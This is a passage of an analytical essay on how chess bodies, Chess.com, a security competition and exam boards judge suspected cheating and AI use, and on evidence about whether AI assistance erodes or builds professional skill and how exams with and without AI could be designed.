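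On 3 July 2026 the panel upheld eight of the eleven charges against Kramnik. It was unanimous on cyberbullying and on failing to be a role model. By two votes to one, it upheld the charges of disrespect, harassment, psychological abuse, unjustified accusations, reckless accusations of cheating and failure to cooperate. It dismissed the other three, which concerned integrity, accountability and reputational harm, partly because Kramnik had offered FIDE his help and partly because players must bring their own claims for damage to their reputations.

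The panel banned Kramnik for two years and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community. It suspended the second year of the ban on condition that he commits no further breach during a three-year probation. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. By comparison, in a cheating case, FIDE took away the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko's title and banned him for two years, with a further suspended period.

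The panel's chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed with the majority on five of the charges. He argued that publishing statistics was not an accusation, and that other leading players' public doubts about Titled Tuesday gave Kramnik acceptable grounds for suspicion. The majority considered what readers would foreseeably conclude, and held that general worries about online cheating could not justify accusing a particular person. The second point is hard to answer, because even if one online player in 50 cheats, that rate gives little reason to suspect any particular player.

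The majority also held that an accusation can be unjustified even if it turns out to be true, so FIDE's rule will deter some accurate warnings as well as false ones. FIDE expects people to report suspicions privately instead, which is fair to the accused but protects honest opponents only if officials follow up. Kramnik complained that officials had ignored his reports, and the panel accepted that nothing had come of his offer to cooperate.

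### The appeals, and evidence that will last

Kramnik appealed FIDE's ruling within a week, alleging repeated procedural violations (Алешин, 2026, *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*). He then went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which set a hearing for 4 December 2026 (РИА Новости, 2026, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*). He had begun a civil case against FIDE in Switzerland before the ruling (Schulz, 2025, *Kramnik files lawsuit against FIDE*). In September 2026 he said he was claiming about $675,000 in damages from FIDE in a Lausanne court (РИА Новости, 2026).

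These cases are about how an accuser is treated, so they may do little for a candidate who contests a finding of AI use. But part of the July ruling matters to anyone defending such a finding. FIDE's management had supported much of its complaint with links to web pages. The panel set aside evidence it found not reliable enough, explaining that evidence has to be "frozen in time" because a linked page can change or disappear before an appeal.

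Makers of AI detectors update their software, so an essay flagged in May might pass in November. An exam board that relies on a detector should save the essay, the score and the software version, or the candidate will have no way to check the result on appeal.

### How an accused person can reply

FIDE, Chess.com and RITSEC give accused people very different chances to defend themselves.

| | FIDE | Chess.com | RITSEC |
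|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | FIDE must prove cheating, unless an extreme z-score shifts the burden | After a closure, the player must persuade the site to reverse it | Organisers judge the signs, and some teams must explain their work |
| Standard of proof | "Comfortable satisfaction" | Extremely improbable play, though the rules also allow closure on suspicion | Organisers' judgement, case by case |
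| Reply before the penalty | Yes, with a representative if the player wants one | Not when software closes the account | Sometimes, but not after a made-up flag |
| Confidentiality | Until the investigation ends | Detection methods stay secret, but the site may label the account publicly | An organiser later published a chart marking which leading teams were disqualified |
| Who hears the appeal | A separate chamber, then CAS | The team that also reviews cases | The organisers |

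FIDE sets a low threshold for making a complaint and a high one for punishing a player. A complaint is not manifestly unfounded if a reasonable person would believe, on the evidence, that cheating could have occurred. Investigators must keep the complaint confidential, and anyone who leaks it may face disciplinary action. An honest player may therefore be investigated without the public finding out.

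This protection takes time and money. The Kramnik case lasted nearly eight months from the first complaint to the decision. An appeal within FIDE costs €500, and each side pays its own costs during an investigation. Those demands are reasonable for a grandmaster with a title to lose, but not for a junior accused at a weekend tournament. Chess.com closed about 3,500 accounts a day in early 2025, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, so it could not offer everyone a similar process.

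Chess.com does not show accused players the calculation behind its verdict, so they can deny using an engine but cannot challenge the evidence. The panel in the Kramnik case observed that nobody responsible for a recognised detection system publishes data about named players. Chess.com keeps the data private, but it may announce the verdict on the player's profile. The harm is small if the account has an invented name and much greater if it belongs to a well-known grandmaster.

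Exam bodies can hold a score while they investigate, as LSAC does. This is gentler than finding the candidate guilty and then hearing an appeal, but the body should set a time limit and tell the candidate what it is investigating.

### What the appeal rates mean

Chess.com closed about 314,000 accounts in the first three months of 2025, reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2 percent of them, or about 56. RITSEC reversed one disqualification after about twenty appeals, according to sylvie.fyi, and the organiser apologised to the team by name. With so few appeals, even if each had the same chance of success, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to 25 percent.

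A low rate of successful appeals could mean that Chess.com makes few mistakes, as the company suggests, or that its appeals team hardly ever recognises an innocent person. Cheats can appeal too, so even a good team will reject nearly all appeals if nearly all the people who appeal are guilty.

Chess.com's published appeal rate could be the same even if the site made 28 times as many mistakes. Suppose it wrongly closed 112 accounts in those three months, about one closure in 2,800. If half of those players appealed and the site recognised its mistake in every case, it would grant 56 appeals. Now suppose it wrongly closed 3,140 accounts, or one closure in 100. If half of those players appealed and the site recognised its mistake in only one case in 28, it would again grant 56.

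The appeals may be weak. Players don't know the evidence against them, and the same team handles both case reviews and appeals. Only about 9 percent of the closures led to an appeal, but an honest hobbyist may move to another site instead of appealing.

Chess.com also says it has received hundreds of confessions, which suggests that many of its account closures were right. But in several of the confessions it quotes, the player asks for the account back or for another chance, and an innocent player might confess for the same reason.

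About one in five of the teams that RITSEC disqualified filed an appeal. Some said they hadn't read the rule against AI, which might make them less blameworthy but would not make the finding wrong. sylvie.fyi reports that others could not understand how the organisers knew AI had written their scripts. The organiser took this as a sign of how little those teams understood. But an honest team with an unusual style would have been just as puzzled, and the same people who had found its work suspicious would have heard its appeal.

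### How sure an organiser should be

The case for demanding near-certainty starts with how hard it is to prove innocence, since people seldom have a record showing that they did not consult a chatbot. An undetected cheat usually harms many opponents a little, whereas a false finding can take a title or a career from one innocent person, who may remain under suspicion even after winning an appeal. Organisers can also reduce the harm from undetected cheating by supervising the next event more closely.

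People who favour acting on weaker evidence reply that those who lose to cheats are innocent too. These people outnumber the wrongly accused, and they get no hearing, since most never learn that a cheat took their place. Cheats who know that organisers need near-certainty can limit how much help they use to stay below that threshold. Honest entrants may then leave or start cheating themselves. One master who confessed to Chess.com explained that he had been sure others were using an engine too.

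The two sides disagree about how much worse it is to punish an honest entrant than to let a cheat go. If punishing an honest entrant does *k* times as much harm, and the probability of guilt given the evidence is *p*, then the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *k* from punishing and *p* from doing nothing. Punishment does less expected harm only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the organiser needs a probability above 50 percent. If a false finding is nine times as bad, the organiser needs more than 90 percent. FIDE's range of 99 to 99.9 percent makes sense if a false finding is between 99 and 999 times as bad.

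Higher stakes can make both mistakes worse, so they do not always raise *k*. They do make it more valuable to find out more before deciding. A licensing body could offer a suspected candidate a supervised resit, with different questions and no finding of misconduct. Even a moderate suspicion could justify a resit, because it does far less damage than either mistake. Nerves or a bad day could explain a poor result, so it would not prove that the candidate had cheated the first time, but the body would at least have avoided licensing someone on a doubtful score.

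When the penalty is light, organisers can act on less evidence. Valve was willing to remove a player from one match on suspicion, which would be far too little evidence for a five-year ban. Chess.com can accept more mistakes when it closes new hobby accounts than when it closes grandmasters' accounts.

The evidence an organiser needs also depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that one player in 10,000 cheats at the board. At that rate, FIDE can be 99 percent sure that a player cheated only if the evidence is about a million times more likely to come from a cheat than from an honest player. In a contest where half the entrants cheat, the evidence would need to be only 99 times more likely to come from a cheat. RITSEC could therefore be as sure as FIDE with much weaker evidence, if its organisers judged correctly how common AI use was. But an honest team would then fall under suspicion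 partly because of what other teams had done.

Organisers can avoid some of these decisions by preventing cheating, but preventive checks burden honest entrants too. *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play* (Pein, 2025), a fierce attack on FIDE's checks, reproduces a letter from Nigel Povah about the world team championships for seniors, where officials reportedly searched two players for about 30 minutes after a 15-move draw. Povah asked whether anyone had ever caught a cheat in seniors' chess, and suggested much harsher penalties for those caught. Harsher penalties might allow fewer searches, but they would do more harm to anyone wrongly found guilty.

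### Testing the judges and the appeals

Organisers could learn how to interpret their appeal rates by testing reviewers on cases where the truth is known. Chess.com, for example, could collect 100 sets of unusually strong games that its software had flagged as suspicious but that honest players had played under constant camera surveillance. It could add 100 sets by volunteers told to use an engine. Reviewers would treat all 200 as ordinary appeals, without knowing which were which.

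Suppose the reviewers cleared 90 of the 100 honest volunteers and none of those who cheated. If they were equally accurate on real appeals, 56 reversals would imply that about 62 of the 28,000 people who appealed were honest, and Chess.com's confidence would look justified. If they cleared only five of the honest volunteers, 56 reversals would imply about 1,120 honest people. The test would have to include volunteers who took only one or two hints in a game, because reviewers who recognise only blatant cheating would otherwise seem more accurate than they are.

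The site would still need to know how many honest players never appeal. It could give the same reviewers a random sample of closed accounts whose owners had not appealed, then correct the result for the errors measured in the test. If RITSEC entered test teams to measure its checkers' errors, any that were disqualified could appeal in the normal way. An exam board could test its misconduct panel with a mix of answers that candidates had written in its own exam halls and answers that AI had helped to write.

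## Whether unaided skill is still worth certifying

Supervision and detection burden honest people, so an organiser who forbids AI needs a reason to care what people can do without it. In sport, an obvious reason is that people enjoy seeing what a person can do, which is why they still play and watch chess although engines play it far better. That reason is enough to justify AtCoder's planned Human Only division.

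A professional credential differs from a sporting prize because the public uses it to predict how someone will work. If accountants do all their work with AI, testing them without it makes sense only if their marks help predict how well they will work with AI or cope when it goes wrong. A mathematics olympiad medal is a sporting prize, but universities also use it to predict how applicants will do. The olympiad can keep its ban on AI for the sake of the sport, and universities can judge separately whether the medal still predicts anything they need to know.

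Universities disagree about their own exams too. In November 2026 the Office for Students, England's university regulator, criticised some assessments as "not fit for purpose". *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (Rust, 2026) reports that The Guardian summarised the regulator's advice as a return to traditional exams and in-person presentations, and argues that universities need not scrap coursework. Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) reports that one provost thought such exams would test students' skills poorly.

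### Catching the machine's mistakes

People who want to keep AI out of professional exams argue that practitioners must be able to notice when AI is wrong and to work without it when it fails. They add that people who always have AI available will lose these abilities or never acquire them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 80 percent of the time and very experienced readers 82 percent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20 and 46 percent. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would get wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers.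 Still, an exam in which the AI made no mistakes would have hidden nearly all of the difference between the two groups.

Unaided skill probably helps more when the AI's answer is harder to check. A doctor can check a highlighted spot on a scan by looking at it, but Sánchez suggests that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Nobody has tested this directly. If it is right, a physician who cannot diagnose alone will be a poor judge of a program's diagnoses.

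But knowing the subject is not enough. Judges in more than 40 countries have dealt with lawyers who cited nonexistent cases, and a public database lists more than 1,900 rulings about this, according to Kaplan's *How should professional exams test AI skills* (2026). Almost all of these lawyers were competent by the standard of their qualifications and could have looked the cases up, but they did not.

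In a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, the readers' median detection rate on cancers that the AI had missed was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they worked with the AI, Sánchez reports. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Even so, an unaided exam would have certified an ability that these readers often failed to use when they worked with the AI.

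Software can also fail without anyone noticing. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. A doctor who can recognise sepsis unaided may save a patient whom the program misses. But a single doctor sees too few patients to calculate the program's error rate, so hospitals need to audit their software as well as examine their staff.

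### Whether skill fades

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared 795 of the centres' colonoscopies from the three months before with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience.

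Doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4 percent of unaided colonoscopies, down from 28.4 percent, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Zhou, a specialist at Stanford, doubts that the two groups of patients were comparable. It is unclear from the study whether patients were randomly chosen to be examined without AI in the second period. If doctors tended to use the software on patients they thought likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer. The study also omits how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. However, the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate.

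A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
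|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither group ended significantly better or worse than it began. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three improved.

This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent. The trial also left out the smallest polyps, which people may be most likely to overlook.

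Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may therefore be temporary. Even a temporary decline would matter if the software stopped working, because doctors would have been relying on it until then.

Other evidence suggests that AI does not harm unaided skill and may even improve it. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after they began to use AI, though general improvement with practice may have masked a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI later did better on their own, but it covered only six doctors.

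A licensing exam at the start of a career cannot detect whether skill fades later. The Polish doctors had qualified decades earlier. A licensing body worried about this would have to test practitioners repeatedly or review a sample of their unaided work. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialists, already sends doctors regular questions online, but it too has had to deal with cheating. It monitors AI tools for leaked questions, has suspended a small number of doctors, and is making the worst offenders take a supervised exam.

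### Whether it forms at all

Students have more to lose than experts, because they may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial of nearly 1,000 school pupils that Ansari cites. It took place at one large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, in about fifty classes and over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and some without AI.

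Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the unaided group on the practice problems, then 17 percent worse on a test without it. Those with the hint-giving version did 127 percent better in practice and about the same as the unaided group on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Withholding the answers prevented most of the harm, but the gains in practice did not carry over to the test. Similarly, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative AI alone may not be enough* that an AI tutor raised the homework marks of students learning to write mathematical proofs but had no significant effect on their exams, in a study of 148 students.

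*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a more recent trial with a better result. In it, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the computer rooms allowed AI. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a test without AI. Students from the rooms that had allowed it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

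Most of the students who used AI had it explain things to them, while about 9 percent had it do the work. Those who had it do the work handed in better essays than students without AI, but they had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote unaided. The group was tiny, perhaps seven people, and they had chosen how to use AI, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The fixed time limit may explain why this trial turned out better than the Turkish one. Students at home can use AI to finish sooner. By late 2025, American high-school students on one learning platform were spending 31 percent less time on each word problem than before chatbots spread, according to a study described in FutureEd's *From the Field*. Time spent on graphing problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot, hardly changed. The full study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), concludes that students also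 learned less.

Results for working adults are mixed too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers wrote better unaided after working with an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. In another study, software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library did substantially worse on an unaided test. The people who most need to build a skill seem to be at greatest risk, but the two studies are too different to establish a rule.

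This is a reason to hold some exams without AI, but not to keep AI out of lessons. The students who learned least can get the highest marks for AI-assisted work, and students who know an unaided exam is coming have a reason to ask the chatbot for explanations instead of answers.

### Testing the person and the machine together

People who want AI allowed in exams argue that candidates will have it at work, so an exam without it tests them for a job that no longer exists. They add that because a person can do better with AI than alone, the public should want the people who use it best.

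The strongest evidence for that last point comes from breast screening in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. With AI, the system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them find cancers. Without it, two radiologists read every scan. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. Sánchez adds that AI reduced the reading workload by about 44 percent.

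The trial is good evidence for using AI in screening, though *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that it is still the only randomised trial to show higher detection, and that it tested one system in one country. The trial shows very little about individual skill. The researchers compared two ways of organising a clinic, and some of the gain may have come from how the software chose which scans got a second reader. They did not test the radiologists without AI afterwards, so the detection rates cannot show whether any radiologist's unaided skill had improved or declined. The rates also do not show which radiologists worked best with the software.

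An examiner needs to know whether the people who are best alone are also best with AI. If they are, an unaided exam will pick the right people even though nobody works without AI. Testing with AI is worth the trouble only if it would rank candidates differently.

There is some reason to think it might. In the Norwegian trial, the software helped less experienced doctors but had no measurable effect on experienced ones. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with it and 74 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why access helped so little. The doctors may have asked the program poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. GPT-4 is far weaker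 than current models, so the gap between the doctors and the model alone may now be wider.

That result also shows a weakness in exams that allow AI. An examiner who marked only the final answers would have given the highest score to a candidate who copied everything from the program, even though an employer could get the same answers by subscribing to the program instead of hiring that candidate.

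### How examiners mark the human part

Denmark has tried to assess pupils' own ability by having them speak. Styrelsen for Undervisning og Kvalitet's *Forsøg med prøverne i engelsk A (stx)* (2025) invited schools to pilot new oral and written papers for the school-leaving English exams in summer 2026. Malay Mail (2025) reports that after receiving their topic for the oral exam, pupils had an hour to prepare with "all available tools, including generative AI", then had to present in person. They could get a good outline from a chatbot but had to explain it in English without one.

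The government has since become more cautious about AI elsewhere. In August 2026 it required pupils to defend major written assignments done at home, according to TechRepublic's *Denmark Adds Oral Defenses to Curb AI Cheating in High Schools* (2026). One person quoted by CNN (2026) said the measures included preparing for oral exams without AI, which would be the opposite of the pilot's approach.

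Accountancy bodies mostly allow AI in exam preparation or add it to the syllabus, but don't let candidates use it during exams. SAICA's *Use of AI in preparation for APC Exam* (2025) accepts that candidates in South Africa may use chatbots "responsibly and appropriately" during the pre-release period before its final professional exam. CIPFA, the British body for public finance, allows AI in assessed coursework only as a clearly referenced source and bans it from live exams. CIMA, the body for management accountants, has set questions about generative AI since January 2026 and added the topic to a case-study exam that May, according to PQ magazine's *CIMA syllabus updates for GenAI*.

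ACCA is taking a similar path while it brings candidates back into exam centres. ACCA says the qualification it will introduce in mid-2027 has AI and technology "woven into" it, and PQ magazine's *ACCA qualification redefined* lists Performance with Data Analysis as one of the new papers. These changes affect what candidates study, but a candidate can correctly answer questions about the risks of AI and still accept a bad answer from a chatbot.

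Some technology certificates go much further and allow or even require AI. TCM Security's *AI tools and certification exams* lets candidates for its security certificates use AI if they disclose how and the work demonstrates their "own understanding and judgment". Certificates.dev's *Can I use AI during the exam?* requires candidates to use AI, because the exam tests how well they direct it.

Kaplan, an exam provider with a commercial interest in new kinds of test, proposes testing basic knowledge without AI and judgement with it. Examiners would score whether candidates spot false or invented statements, justify overruling a recommendation, improve on a first draft, and know when to rely on the software. Each skill would have to correspond to something an examiner can observe. A medical candidate, for instance, might have to find what is missing from an AI system's list of possible diagnoses.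 Kaplan concedes that most of the work of designing such exams remains.

Spotting errors is the easiest of these to score, but examiners would have to penalise candidates for rejecting good advice as well as for accepting bad advice. Suppose two candidates see the same 40 AI recommendations, ten of them wrong. The first rejects 20, including nine of the bad ones. The second rejects only eight, all of them bad. The first catches one more error but also rejects 11 good recommendations, which would make the software much less useful at work. Which candidate is better depends on the harm each kind of mistake does, so a medical board and an accountancy body might reasonably rank them differently.

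Candidates who know that a quarter of the recommendations are wrong will also be more alert than they would be in ordinary work, where perhaps one in a hundred is wrong. A long exam with only one or two wrong recommendations would be more realistic, but it would measure each candidate's vigilance very imprecisely.

### The calculator precedent

Kaplan compares handing routine work to AI with using a calculator, and mathematics exams offer a model. In England, pupils take one GCSE mathematics paper without a calculator and two with one, so examiners can still test arithmetic while setting more realistic problems in the other two papers.

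The comparison with calculators supports splitting an exam, but a chatbot leaves the candidate less to do. A pupil with a basic calculator still has to read the problem and decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can read the problem, choose the method and write out the explanation. A calculator also gives the same correct answer to everyone who presses the same keys, so pupils rarely need to check for anything but their own typing errors. Chatbots make mistakes that look like good answers, differ in price and change between sittings. If an exam board approved a particular AI for a June paper, its December candidates might have a much better one, and the board would struggle to hold both groups to the same standard.

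### Following candidates into practice

A review of studies covering more than a million physicians linked results in traditional licensing and certification exams to later patient outcomes, complaints to regulators and malpractice payments, according to ABIM, which runs such exams. ABIM also reports that the endocrinologists who scored highest on its online assessment were more likely to prescribe a recommended diabetes treatment. Most of this evidence must come from doctors who practised before AI was common, and there seems to be no comparable evidence yet for exams that allow AI.

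A licensing body could collect evidence on whether unaided skill is still worth certifying by having the same candidates sit one exam with AI assistance and one without. It would still award licences based on the existing exam, and would keep the other result from candidates and employers. Several years later, it would check which result had better predicted serious errors, complaints and the quality of a sample of each person's work.

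The study would have to be large, because serious errors are rare. If 5 percent of 2,000 new practitioners received a serious complaint, that would be only 100 people. Suppose 40 of them had scored in the lowest quarter on the exam with AI and 30 in the lowest quarter on the exam without it, including 20 who were in the lowest quarter on both. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. With 8,000 practitioners and the same proportions, it would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

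Researchers should count people's errors separately for when the AI is right, when it is wrong and when it is unavailable. The exam with AI might better predict ordinary work, and the unaided exam might better predict who copes when the AI fails. A certifying body could then weight the two exams by how often failures happen and how much harm they do. The study should also compare how well each exam predicts performance after one year and after five, since skill at directing the AI of 2026 may be of little use by 2031, while knowledge of anatomy or tax law may stay useful longer.

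Having everyone sit both papers would not show how the exam affects the way people prepare. To measure that, training programmes would have to be randomly assigned to teach for an exam with AI or for one without. If trainees who expected to have AI learned less and later made more errors, a regulator would have good reason to keep the unaided paper, even if the AI-assisted paper better predicted who would do well.
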